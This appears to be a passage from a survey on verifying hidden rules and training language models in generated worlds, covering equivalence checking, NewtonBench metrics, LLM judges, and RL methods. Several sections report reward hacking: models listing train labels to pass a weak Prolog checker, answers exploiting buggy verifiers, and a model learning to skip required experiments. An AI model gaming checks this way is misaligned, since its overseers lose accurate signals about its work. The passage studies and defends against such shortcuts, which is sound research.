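The pendulum check works because there are only 315 inputs. If rules are programs that take any whole number, no verifier can decide in every case whether two rules are equivalent.

A perfect equivalence checker is impossible because it could be used to decide, for every program P, whether P eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Given P, one can write a program Q that takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and returns 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. Q is equivalent to the program "always return 0" exactly when P never stops, so checking whether these two programs are equivalent would determine whether P stops.

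Requiring every submitted rule to finish doesn't make it easy to check whether the rule is the true one. For example, let Q(n) return 1 if some even number from 4 to n is not the sum of two primes, and 0 otherwise. Q always finishes, but to decide whether it is equivalent to "always return 0", a verifier would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since 1742.

Testing can still prove that two such programs differ, because one input with different outputs is enough, but it cannot prove that they are the same, however many outputs match.

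### Domains and languages that allow a full comparison

Limiting the inputs avoids the problem. If a family uses lists of at most five digits, there are 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 possible lists, and a verifier can run both programs on all of them. The verifier also needs a time limit, in case a submitted program never stops.

Restricting the language in which rules are written can make it possible to check whether two rules are equivalent with finitely many tests, even when there are infinitely many inputs. For example, two polynomials in x of degree at most d are identical if they agree at d + 1 distinct points. Since x·x + 3·x and x·(x + 3) both have degree 2, a verifier can confirm that they are the same rule by comparing them at three values of x.

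A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. Suppose the hidden automaton accepts strings with an even number of a's. It has two states, "even" and "odd". The solver submits an automaton with four states, 0 to 3, that counts the a's, returns to 0 after the fourth, and accepts in states 0 and 2. The verifier runs both machines side by side and records each pair of states they reach:

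$$(\text{even}, 0) \to (\text{odd}, 1) \to (\text{even}, 2) \to (\text{odd}, 3) \to (\text{even}, 0).$$

After four a's the pairs repeat, and the machines agree in all four, so they agree on every string. If the submitted machine accepted only in state 0, they would disagree on the string "aa", which leads to the pair (even, 2). Two automata with ten states each can reach at most 100 pairs, so this comparison is quick.

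In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no program can always decide whether two formulas are equal if they can combine sines, exponentials and absolute values with constants such as π. Physics formulas commonly use these functions, so a symbolic checker has to rely on simplification rules, which detect many equal formulas but miss others.

### Fit and form in *NewtonBench*

Zheng and colleagues considered such rules too brittle for *NewtonBench*, their benchmark of altered physical laws, and used a language model to make the comparison instead. Their "symbolic accuracy" is 1 if the model judges the submitted law mathematically equivalent to the hidden one and 0 otherwise. The comparison ignores the values of constants, since solvers have difficulty determining them precisely from data.

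A second metric measures predictive fit. If y<sub>i</sub> is the true output for test case i and ŷ<sub>i</sub> is the prediction, the root mean squared logarithmic error is

$$\text{RMSLE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\log(\hat y_i + 1) - \log(y_i + 1)\bigr)^2}.$$

When the prediction and the true value are both far above 1, the absolute difference between ln(1 + prediction) and ln(1 + true value) depends almost entirely on their ratio, which suits quantities that span many orders of magnitude. When both are far below 1, the difference stays close to zero even if the prediction is wrong by a large factor. A prediction 100 times too large gives an error of 4.6 if the true value is 1,000, but only 0.09 if the true value is 0.001.

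Mandve and Fernando found further gaps in the benchmark's code. The code takes absolute values before taking the logarithm, so a law that predicts repulsion instead of an equally strong attraction gets a perfect score. It also drops test cases where a prediction is undefined, so a law that fails on part of the domain can still get a good score on the rest. They therefore also report the share of all attempts whose predictions are complete and whose error stays below a threshold.

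The two metrics can disagree in either direction. In an illustration by Zheng and colleagues, a submitted law has a symbolic accuracy of 1.0 but an RMSLE of 1.16. For large outputs, a constant 3.2 times too big would produce that error. *NewtonBench* would count this law as found, although its predictions are poor. A formula can also be numerically accurate but have the wrong form, which is why *LLM-AutoSciLab* calls symbolic accuracy the stricter metric. It is stricter for close approximations, but a symbolic match can still predict poorly.

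The difference between the metrics shows more clearly when measurements are noisy. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini readings with random errors at four levels from 0.0001 to 0.1. The smallest level reduced symbolic accuracy by 13–15%. As the noise rose further, symbolic accuracy kept falling while RMSLE stayed relatively stable, so someone who tracked only this prediction error would have missed most of the decline. A plausible reason is that noise makes several formulas fit almost equally well, so the model picks the wrong one without predicting much worse.

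Models can also rank differently depending on whether they are scored by the share of laws they find or by their average error. In the October 2025 results, GPT-5-mini found more laws than Gemini 2.5 Flash (51.5% vs. 48.3%) but had a larger average error (0.96 vs. 0.83). A code interpreter raised the share of laws that Qwen3-235B found from 29.9% to 35.1%, but the model's error also rose, from 2.01 to 2.29.

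### How often the judge is wrong

Zheng and colleagues report that their judge agreed with human experts in 98.3% of cases. Agreement was similar in other studies of equation discovery. In *LLM-ACES* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with a manual review on 98.4% of comparisons. In *SR-Scientist* (2025), the judge votes ten times on each equation, and people verify its assessments. In a preliminary study of 121 cases, that judge agreed with people 98.3% of the time when its votes were unanimous.

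A judge's error rate near 2% could matter a great deal for weak models. Suppose a model finds 5% of laws, and the judge misgrades 1.7% of right answers and 1.7% of wrong ones. About a quarter of the answers the judge accepts would be wrong.

The *NewtonBench* results suggest that the judge accepts fewer than 1.7% of wrong answers, at least when the answers are poor. GPT-4.1-mini made 432 attempts without a code interpreter on the benchmark's three hardest combinations of law and system, and the judge accepted none. At a rate of 1.7%, it would be expected to accept about seven. The judge's mistakes may be mostly near misses from stronger models, which are also the answers that training would reward.

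The verdict also depends on the judge's instructions. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the judging procedure of LLM-SRBench, a set of 239 equation problems. GPT-4o replaces the numbers in the stated and true formulas with placeholders and checks whether some values would make them equivalent. If a judge treated exponents as placeholders too, 1/r² and 1/r³ would count as the same law. The judge in *LLM-ACES* keeps exponents and requires them to agree within 0.005. It also expands products, collects like terms and applies identities only where they hold over the range of the data.

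The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer, because *NewtonBench* uses GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.6, according to Mandve and Fernando.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A judge can only assess a written rule, so when a network only makes predictions, researchers need another way to find out what it has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined what a network had learned about planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position, using ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

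They then continued training the network on a different output, the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had worked out Newton's law while learning to predict orbits should need few examples for this. For our own solar system, the researchers gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions elsewhere were poor. They also trained it on force strengths from thousands of other systems and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was

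$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

which doesn't mention distance at all. As a control, they applied the same search to a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law every time.

The control shows that the search works on good force predictions, but the network had a harder task, because it was given only positions. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, yet its path around a far heavier star hardly depends on that mass. The network therefore couldn't have inferred the force strength from the orbit alone, even if it had learned the correct law of gravity. A further test by Vafa and colleagues largely answers this objection. They trained a network on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, whose motions do reveal both masses. The formula they extracted was still wrong, with the force proportional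 to m₁/e<sup>r</sup>. The network also got the directions and relative strengths of the forces in our own solar system wrong, and these don't depend on a planet's mass.

An experiment with the board game Othello hinted at what networks learn instead. The researchers trained networks on game transcripts and later asked them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but allowed the same legal moves as the true ones, so the networks had apparently needed only part of the board to predict the next move.

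Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the planetary result depends on the network's design. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this poorly, which made distances hard to compute. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The network then learned to fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue the curve, much as Kepler described orbits. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, its internal activity came to represent the force.

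The equation of motion makes this plausible. For a short time step Δt,

$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} + \vec a(\vec r_i)\,\Delta t^2,$$

so a network that sees only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration a. With a long record, it can fit an ellipse and ignore forces. Their simplified orbits all circle the same fixed mass, which makes the force easier to learn than in the original data. But for orbits of this kind, accurate prediction is compatible with either method, so a verifier that scored only predicted positions would give both the same reward.

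### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

Language models can exploit a weak check even when they do have to state a rule. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied this on the train puzzles from the *SLR* generator. A small example has two trains. `train0` has a red car and goes east, and `train1` has a blue car and goes west. The prompt asks for a short logical rule that captures the pattern behind the labels. A good answer is:

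`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

In words, a train goes east if it has a red car. But a model can also answer:

`eastbound(train0).`

This only repeats a label. It is valid Prolog and gives the right direction for both trains, so a verifier that checks only the labels accepts it. On larger puzzles, GPT-5 mini listed the eastbound trains one by one in this way. GPT-5 once gave a list that looked like a rule, in which a train goes east if it has car0_1 or another car on a list ending with car10_1. Each car belongs to one train, so this still lists the eastbound trains one by one.

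Helff and colleagues detect such answers by testing each one again on a copy of the puzzle with new names. `train0` becomes `t1` and its car becomes `c1`, but the car is still red. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because no train in the copy is named `train0`. An answer that passes the label check but fails the renaming check counts as a shortcut. They call this method isomorphic perturbation testing because the two puzzles have the same structure. It doesn't require access to the model's weights or reasoning.

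They gave each model 1,000 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. These are results for the 250 hardest:

| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Passes renaming check | Shortcuts (of 250) | Passes label check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumably | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | presumably | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | presumably | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | presumably | 8% | 0 | 8% |
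| GPT-5 nano | presumably | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | yes | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | yes | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-5 chat | presumably not | 14% | 0 | 14% |
| GPT-4o | presumably not | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| Ministral-3 14B | no | 7% | 0 | 7% |

The last column counts both the shortcuts and the answers that passed the renaming check. By the label check alone, GPT-5 nano would beat GPT-5 by a wide margin, although it found a rule that passed the renaming check in only 3% of these puzzles.

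Shortcuts became more common as puzzles got harder and as models reasoned longer. Helff and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini produced no shortcuts across all 1,000 puzzles at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. None of the eight models trained without RLVR produced any.

The counts support a weaker claim than Helff and colleagues' conclusion that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the GPT models, so we can only presume which of them had RLVR. OLMo-3 7B and 32B were trained with RLVR and took no shortcuts, though OLMo-3.1, which had more of it, took 13. GPT-5 mini took none at low effort, so training can't be the only factor. Only about half of the Ministral models' answers were valid Prolog, so fewer could pass either check.

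Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a pair of training runs. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3-7B, on the train puzzles for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the label check and the other with the renaming check. They measured both rewards throughout each run. In the label-check run, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. The label reward then kept climbing while the renaming reward levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum reward of 10. In the renaming-check run, the gap stayed near zero. The weaker check therefore caused the listing in this experiment, and the stronger one prevented it.

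The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one kind of task and, because of computing costs, trained only a 7-billion-parameter model. Results may differ for other reasoning tasks or larger models. A gap near zero shows that the second copy wasn't earning rewards by naming trains, but not how many rules it learned to find.

### A shortcut that survives renaming

A model can list the trains without using their names. Suppose every train has two cars, and each car has one of five colours, two lengths, two wall types and three roofs. That makes 60 kinds of car and 60 × 60 = 3,600 kinds of train. The hidden rule is "has a red car", and 1,296 kinds of train satisfy it.

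A solver that sees 16 different eastbound trains could answer with a complete description of each. It might answer that a train goes east if its first car is red, short, single-walled and flat-roofed and its second is blue, long, double-walled and open, or if it fits one of 15 other such descriptions. Every eastbound train in the puzzle fits its own description and no westbound train fits any, so the answer passes the label check. It also passes the renaming check, because renaming doesn't change the attributes. Yet it covers only 16 of the 1,296 kinds of eastbound train, or 1.2%. Helff and colleagues would count this answer as a success, so their figures are a lower limit on the number of shortcuts.

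A length limit would rule out this particular answer, which has 128 conditions, eight for each train, while the hidden rules in *SLR* have at most five. But a short rule can also separate the trains in the puzzle and still be wrong.

Testing the stated rule on new trains is a more general remedy. The verifier has the hidden rule, so it can generate trains the solver has never seen and label them correctly. A single new eastbound train exposes the list of descriptions about 99% of the time. Rules that are almost right are harder to catch. "Has a red car, unless both cars are red" is wrong for only 144 of the 3,600 kinds of train, so a test on 20 random trains would miss the error about 44% of the time. Comparing the stated rule with the hidden one on all 3,600 kinds always catches it.

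With six cars per train, there would be about 47 billion kinds of train, too many to test for every answer during training. The verifier could instead sample trains near the rule's boundary, for example by taking an eastbound train and changing one attribute at a time. *SLR* already pairs trains in this way for its easiest puzzles.

### Looking for leaks before training

A verifier also has to find the rule in the model's text, and mistakes at this step are easy to exploit too. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests verifiers by fuzzing, or feeding a program many awkward inputs to see where it fails. Ray wrote verifiers for arithmetic, code and structured commands to software tools, gave them deliberate but realistic bugs, and compared them with stricter versions on the same answers.

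The buggy arithmetic verifier accepted a response if its first number was correct, and it passed 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and reading the number exactly brought it to zero. A search given only the verifier's accept-or-reject decisions found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. When Ray repeatedly kept and varied the highest-scoring answer templates, the average reward from the buggy verifier reached 0.97, but only 15% of the answers were correct.

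Ray planted these bugs himself and didn't train a language model, so the rates are weak evidence of how common such bugs are. But he also tested Math-verify, an existing open-source answer checker, and it accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right value appeared somewhere in the text but not as a stated final answer. A verifier for hidden rules could make the same mistake if it searched the whole response for a match, and a model could then earn the reward by listing every rule it could think of.

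A stricter checker in the same test accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and rejected none of the 40 right ones, but it could read only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for math-verify. Ray warns that an overly strict checker may reject valid answers in unfamiliar formats.

Not every leak changes what a model learns. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the ordinary gaps in MBPP, the set of coding tasks mentioned earlier, whose tests accept some wrong programs. He preregistered the main comparisons before collecting the data. In one arm, the reward depended on the original tests, about three per task, and in the other, on about 105 additional tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the 250 tasks and the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model.

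After 400 steps, the arm with more tests was ahead by only 0.20 percentage points on new tasks, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely given the data. The weaker original tests had still rewarded incorrect programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the additional ones, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong, after weighting. Some of the others failed because the tests were faulty. This part of the analysis wasn't preregistered, but the shares for two other small models were also large, at 45% and 63%.

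Zhang found no sign that the model learned to exploit the gaps in the coding tests. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. In the run by Helff and colleagues, by contrast, the difference between rewarded and correct answers appeared halfway through training and kept growing. One likely reason is that listing labels is rewarded in every train puzzle, whereas the gaps in coding tests differ from task to task, so no single shortcut works on all of them. The two studies also used models of different sizes, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

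He could predict where the wrong rewards would occur. Before training, he drew 16 solutions to each task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. The rank correlation between these counts and the wrong rewards in training was 0.80. A designer of generated worlds could run the same check with the hidden rule as the stricter test. This check would miss a shortcut that the untrained model never tries, so the designer would have to repeat it during training.

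## Training language models in generated worlds

A verifier scores each attempt 1 or 0, and a training method uses these scores to update the model's parameters. Researchers can then test for gains on new worlds from the families the model trained on, on worlds from held-out families, and on reasoning tasks that don't resemble the worlds. Gains are easiest to get on new worlds from trained families, because worlds in the same family share a format, a set of possible rules and often a routine that solves most of them.

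### Keeping the attempts that succeed

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the group-testing world with 32 samples and five tests, and names the contaminated sample in two of them. Expert iteration discards the six failures and fine-tunes the model on the two successes. The update makes the model's reasoning and action at each decision in those successes more probable, given what it had seen up to that point. The updated model then plays more worlds, and the cycle repeats.

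Lorup trained Concise-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, in this way. The first three rounds used 12 families, and he kept only 48, 47 and 84 successful episodes. Four more rounds on 23 families gave between 333 and 475 each. In these later rounds he added successful episodes from two stronger models, 81 in the first of these rounds and 17 in the last. He also balanced the episodes across families, because otherwise most of the training data would have come from families the model already solved.

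Expert iteration gets no training data from a family in which the model never succeeds. It also reinforces every step of a successful episode equally. If the model used its first test on a single sample, which gives only 0.20 bits, and then found the contaminated one by a lucky guess, the update makes that inefficient test more likely too.

### Comparing eight attempts at the same world

Group-relative reinforcement learning also uses the failures. The model attempts the same world several times, and the training program subtracts the group's mean reward from the reward of each attempt. With eight attempts, attempt i gets the advantage

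$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j.$$

If two of the eight succeed, the mean is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The update then raises or lowers the probability of everything the model wrote in an attempt, in proportion to that attempt's advantage. If seven succeed, each success gets only +0.125 and the one failure gets −0.875. Expert iteration would keep all seven successes at full weight, even though the model has little left to learn from them.

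When all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. The same happens when all eight succeed. A model that solves a world with probability p produces a mixed group with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

| Success rate on the world | Chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 25% | 90% |
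| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

The best-known version of the method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Two successes in eight then get +1.73 each, and a single success in eight gets +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation gives relatively more weight to worlds that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. It doesn't help when a group has no successes, because every advantage is still zero.

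A designer therefore needs worlds that the model solves some of the time. Lorup added easy entry levels below the ones he evaluated so that a small model could have its first successes, but these weren't enough for the rule-induction family. In the last round of expert iteration, the model solved three quarters of that family's entry-level worlds and none at the core levels, so it still had no successful core-level episodes to learn from. The family probably needs more intermediate levels.

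*RLVE*, the library by Zeng and colleagues, adjusts the difficulty during training instead, but raises it only once the model solves at least 90% of the hardest problems in use. At a 90% success rate, if all the problems are about equally hard, 43% of groups of eight attempts contain only successes, so the model would learn more from harder problems.

### Paying for a good question

A pass-or-fail reward at the end of an episode doesn't show which experiments helped. In the number-triple example, testing (1, 3, 5) gave the solver no information and testing (1, 2, 9) gave 1 bit, but a model that tried both and then succeeded would get the same credit for each. A training program with access to the possible rules can reward each experiment directly.

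Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, did this with Twenty Questions. Let θ be a possible answer, such as "horse", h the questions and replies so far, x the next question and y the reply to it. The expected information gain of the question is

$$\text{EIG}(x) = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid h) \sum_{y} p(y \mid \theta, x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid \theta, x)}{p(y \mid h, x)}.$$

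The fraction compares how likely a reply is if θ is the answer with how likely it is overall. Suppose there are eight equally likely animals, four of them mammals. The reply to "Is it a mammal?" is certain given the animal and has probability 1/2 overall, so the question gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. "Is it cute?" gives no information if the answerer would say "yes" half the time for every animal, because the reply is just as uncertain as for the mammal question but doesn't depend on the animal.

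Kriz and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, on 1,200 unfinished games about animals. At each point, the model made eight separate attempts at reasoning and asking one question. GRPO then compared the eight questions by their expected information gain, calculated over a fixed list of 200 animals. Because the reward is graded, the eight questions seldom tie, and the model can learn from a game that it would go on to lose.

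Rewarding a question for the information it actually produced (its realised gain), rather than its expected gain, rewards luck. With the same eight animals, "Is it a horse?" gives 3 bits if the answer is yes and 0.19 if it is no. Its expected gain is 0.54 bits, about half that of the question about mammals, yet a lucky guess would get three times the reward. A model trained on expected gains solved 43.3% of games about animals it hadn't trained on as targets, compared with 34.0% for a model trained on realised gains. Its questions also gave more information, averaging 0.48 bits compared with 0.42. The expected-gain model did better on plants and countries too, but worse on celebrities, where it solved 17.3% of games and the realised-gain model solved 23.3%.

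Kriz and colleagues found that they had to train the model's reasoning as well as its questions. Letting the untrained model reason before each question lowered its solve rate in every category. A model trained to ask questions without reasoning improved on animals but did worse than the untrained model on plants. The model trained to reason and then ask beat both in all four categories, three of which never appeared in its training. It took 39 seconds to play a game, compared with 40 minutes for BED-LLM, a method that calculates information gains while playing.

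The quality of the reward depends on the list of possible answers used to compute it. When the researchers trained a model with a list of 100 mammals, "Is it a mammal?" earned almost nothing, since every animal on the list was one. That model solved 16.7% of games about animals in general, while a model trained with 100 varied animals solved 41.3%. Even on games about mammals, the model trained with the mammal list did worse. As before, the generator's prior affected what the model learned, in this case which experiments to choose.

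Twenty Questions isn't quite a generated world with a known rule, because GPT-5 estimated how likely each reply was for each animal. A generator for number triples could calculate the reward exactly if the list of possible rules were short enough to check each one. But even an exact information reward doesn't teach a model to draw the right conclusion from what it has learned, so training would still need a verifier for the final answer.

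### Experiments that pay off later

Some useful experiments give no immediate information about the answer. For example, a machine may have several sensors, only one of which works, and a label that identifies the working one. Reading the label gives the experimenter no information about the quantity to be measured, but it shows which sensor to use for the next reading.

Kriz and colleagues tested this in an artificial diagnosis task with 32 diseases and three possible contexts. Each context makes a different set of eight tests informative, and one further test reveals the context. The context has no connection with the disease, so the expected information gain of that test is exactly zero. A reward for the next step alone can never favour it over an informative disease test. With a two-step reward, the value of a test x is

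$$Q_2(x) = \text{EIG}(x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_y\bigl[\max_{x'} \text{EIG}(x' \mid x, y)\bigr],$$

where γ, set to 0.9, discounts what comes later. The context test now has a positive value because the best test after it is worth more than nothing in every context.

The researchers trained two copies of a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, one on each reward. These are the shares of diseases that a perfect statistical reasoner could identify from the tests each copy chose:

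| Tests so far | One-step reward | Two-step reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 75.0% |

After one test, the copy with the two-step reward is at 1 in 32, which is chance, because it used that test on the context. It makes up for this early loss by the third test. The experiment used a single training run for each reward, but the formula makes the mechanism clear, and the gap after five tests is large.

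In Twenty Questions, rewards that looked two or three steps ahead added less than 0.02 bits per question. Splitting the remaining animals roughly in half is already a good plan in that game. Rewards that look further ahead should matter more in worlds where the model must first calibrate an apparatus or find a hidden setting.

To test whether the skill transferred, the researchers trained a separate model on Twenty Questions about diseases and tested it on MediQ, a set of simulated medical consultations. The model asked five questions, GPT-5 played the patient, and another copy of GPT-5 chose a diagnosis from the conversation. For dermatology diseases that weren't in the training list, correct diagnoses rose from 86 to 90 of 95. In specialties outside the training, they rose from 78 to 83 of 92. Four or five extra cases out of more than 90 are weak evidence, though GPT-5 also gave the correct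 diagnosis a higher probability on average in both groups.

### What a small model gained from 23 families

Lorup's expert iteration is a more direct test of training on worlds with known rules. He kept three of the discovery families out of training and compared the model before and after on worlds it had never seen:

| Families | Worlds | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve trained discovery families | 837 | 0.090 | 0.148 |
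| Three held-out discovery families | 216 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Mechanism discrimination (held out) | 72 | 0.153 | 0.250 |
| Counterfeit coin (held out) | 72 | 0.097 | 0.250 |
| Automaton learning (held out) | 72 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The gain on trained families is real but small, and a good part of it doesn't come from better reasoning. Before training, the model often failed a world because it didn't give a validly formatted action, which ended 59% of its group-testing episodes. With training, its success rate in group testing rose from 0.326 (15 of 46 worlds) to 0.804 (37 of 46). Those 22 worlds are almost half of the roughly 49 extra worlds it solved across all twelve families. On the other eleven families, the success rate rose by 0.034.

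Success on the held-out families doubled, from 18 to 36 worlds. But each of these families has close relatives among the trained ones. Finding a counterfeit coin, for instance, requires repeatedly splitting the possibilities, as group testing does. There were also only three held-out families, and when Lorup allowed for the chance that different families would have given different results, the lower end of the interval for the gain was exactly zero.

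In the first phase, the model learned only from its own episodes on 12 families and showed no sign of transfer. Its success on the held-out families was 0.065 at the end of that phase, slightly below the starting level. The whole gain came in the second phase, which had more families, more rounds, and some episodes from stronger models, so the experiment can't show which of these changes helped.

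A model with 27 billion parameters improved in a similar way after two rounds of training on its own successes. On the held-out families, it went from 24 to 46 of 72 on counterfeit coin and from 47 to 51 on mechanism discrimination, while automaton learning stayed at 14. Its gain on the trained families was too small to distinguish from zero. It is odd for training to help more with held-out families than with trained ones. Counterfeit coin accounted for 22 of the 26 extra held-out worlds the model solved.

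Before training, the 9-billion-parameter model solved no worlds in five of the 15 discovery families. After expert iteration, it solved at most one in each of those five. Training improved the model in several other families, but its score stayed at zero in rule induction, the family closest to Wason's task and the most direct test of induction.

### An answer without the experiment

The model also learned a shortcut in the same training run. Some worlds in the causal-intervention family ask for the joint effect of several variables on a target. As in the earlier example of humidity and growth, the initial data are misleading, so a careful solver sets the variables itself. Before training, the model answered 5 of 23 such questions from the initial data alone, and after training it did so for 19 of 24.

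An estimate from the initial data falls within the permitted tolerance by chance in 7% to 16% of worlds. That is well below Lorup's limit for shortcuts, but the model succeeded in only 11% of all its causal worlds before training and 14% after. A weak model can therefore succeed about as often by skipping the experiment as by doing it badly. The filter keeps successful episodes whether or not the model ran the experiment, so some of them train the model to skip it.

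A designer can judge a shortcut by comparing its success rate with that of the model in training, as well as with a fixed limit. For families where success is rare, Lorup recommends a further filter that keeps an episode only if the model ran the experiment that the question calls for. He can apply this filter because his records include every experiment. Like the renaming check that stopped Olmo-3-7B from listing trains, it adds a condition that the shortcut can't meet.

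### Reinforcement learning in a simulated laboratory

Lorup then used group-relative reinforcement learning on two families outside his main suite. In a replication world, the model receives a claim about a treatment, a table of data from the laboratory's own experiment, a budget for new experiments and the laboratory's rule for accepting or rejecting claims. It has to work out what counts as one independent observation. For example, if the experimenters treated whole cages, each cage is one observation, even if it holds ten mice. The model then makes an initial decision on the claim, plans a second experiment within the budget, analyses the results and gives a final decision. The verifier recalculates every analysis the model relies on.

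Each update used 24 new worlds with eight attempts at each. After 16 updates, or 384 worlds, success on 30 unseen replication worlds had risen from 0.221 to 0.721. The starting rate was favourable for training because, if every world had been equally hard, 86% of the groups of eight attempts would have included both successes and failures.

The gain didn't spread to a second family, in which the model has to decide whether two ways of measuring the same substance in patients' samples are interchangeable. Success there was 0.141 before training and 0.125 after. A second run replaced a third of the replication worlds with worlds of this kind:

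| Training | Replication | Method comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None of this reinforcement learning | 0.221 | 0.141 |
| 384 replication worlds | 0.721 | 0.125 |
| 256 replication and 128 method-comparison worlds | 0.583 | 0.328 |

Each run improved the model's performance on the family it trained on. Both families use laboratory data and statistical tools, so one might have expected more transfer between them than between group testing and counterfeit coins. Perhaps the replication run mainly taught the model one sequence of steps. Lorup made only one run of each kind, so the difference between 0.721 and 0.583 may be partly due to chance. After 12 updates, both runs scored 0.646 on replication.

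These results are also further from induction than the puzzles, because the brief states the decision rule and the model has to apply it correctly to data with an unknown effect. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can quickly teach a small model a demanding scientific procedure, but not that the model became better at discovering a rule.

### Solving the problem before building the world

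In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) produced much larger gains with worlds that reward good decisions. Their method, VHD-Play, starts from a mathematical problem that a conventional solver can handle and builds the world around it.

For an inventory world, the generator draws the demand for each product, a shared storage capacity and a fee for placing orders. The solver calculates the most anyone could earn knowing all these numbers, and the program also records what a simple default policy would earn. A language model then receives the problem and a passage from a real document, and writes a setting, a database and at least ten tools to match. The same problem could be set in a hardware shop or at a school supplier. Automatic checks test whether the result runs and agrees with the solved problem. The 3,300 worlds that passed cost between one and three cents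 each.

The player doesn't see the demand table. It can look up some of the missing information through the tools, but every lookup uses up one of its limited turns, and an order can't be undone. If u is what the player earns, u₀ the result of the default policy and u* the best possible result, the reward is

$$r = \frac{u - u_0}{u^* - u_0},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the default earns 100 and the best plan 300, a player that earns 250 gets 0.75. A player can reach a high score without ever stating how demand behaves, or even without working it out completely. This is a third kind of target, besides predictive fit and rule recovery.

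Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on three families with GRPO. On a test with five families of optimisation problems, its average score rose from 0.204 to 0.815. They also gave the same problems to the model in two easier forms:

| Form of the problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Written out in full, for a single answer | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Played step by step, with all the numbers revealed | 0.231 | 0.875 |
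| Played step by step, with the numbers hidden | 0.204 | 0.815 |

Before training, the model could solve these problems on paper but failed when it had to carry a plan through many steps, even when no information was hidden. In one seven-period task, the untrained model spent 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three periods and scored 0, while the trained model planned all seven periods at once and scored 1.

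The comparison between the last two rows matters most for induction. Training added 0.644 to the score when the numbers were revealed and 0.611 when they were hidden. The model improved just as much when it had nothing to find out, so most of the gain must come from better planning and execution. Hiding the numbers lowered the untrained model's score by 0.027 and the trained model's by 0.060, and routing was the only one of the five families in which training made this drop smaller. The untrained model scored so low that it had little to lose from missing information, so these figures don't prove that training failed to improve the model's search for information. In one example, the trained model inspected all eight items before planning, while the untrained model acted after seeing four.

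The model improved on all eight families it hadn't trained on, which is broader evidence of transfer than Lorup's three. The average score rose by 0.56 on new worlds from the three trained families and by 0.63 on unseen optimisation families. It rose less, by 0.24 and 0.16, on two groups of unseen families whose structure differs more, in the kind of decision they require or in what the player may observe.

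Shen and colleagues also made one kind of problem harder by adding items and time periods, and trained a separate copy of the model at each of four sizes. Training raised the score from 0.432 to 0.843 with 6 items and 5 periods, and from 0.085 to 0.946 with 11 of each. At a starting score of 0.085, a pass-or-fail reward would give the model very few successes to learn from, whereas a graded reward can also distinguish a poor plan from a slightly better one. Rule recovery has no such natural scale, and partial credit for predictive fit would again reward wrong rules.

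### Gains on other reasoning tasks

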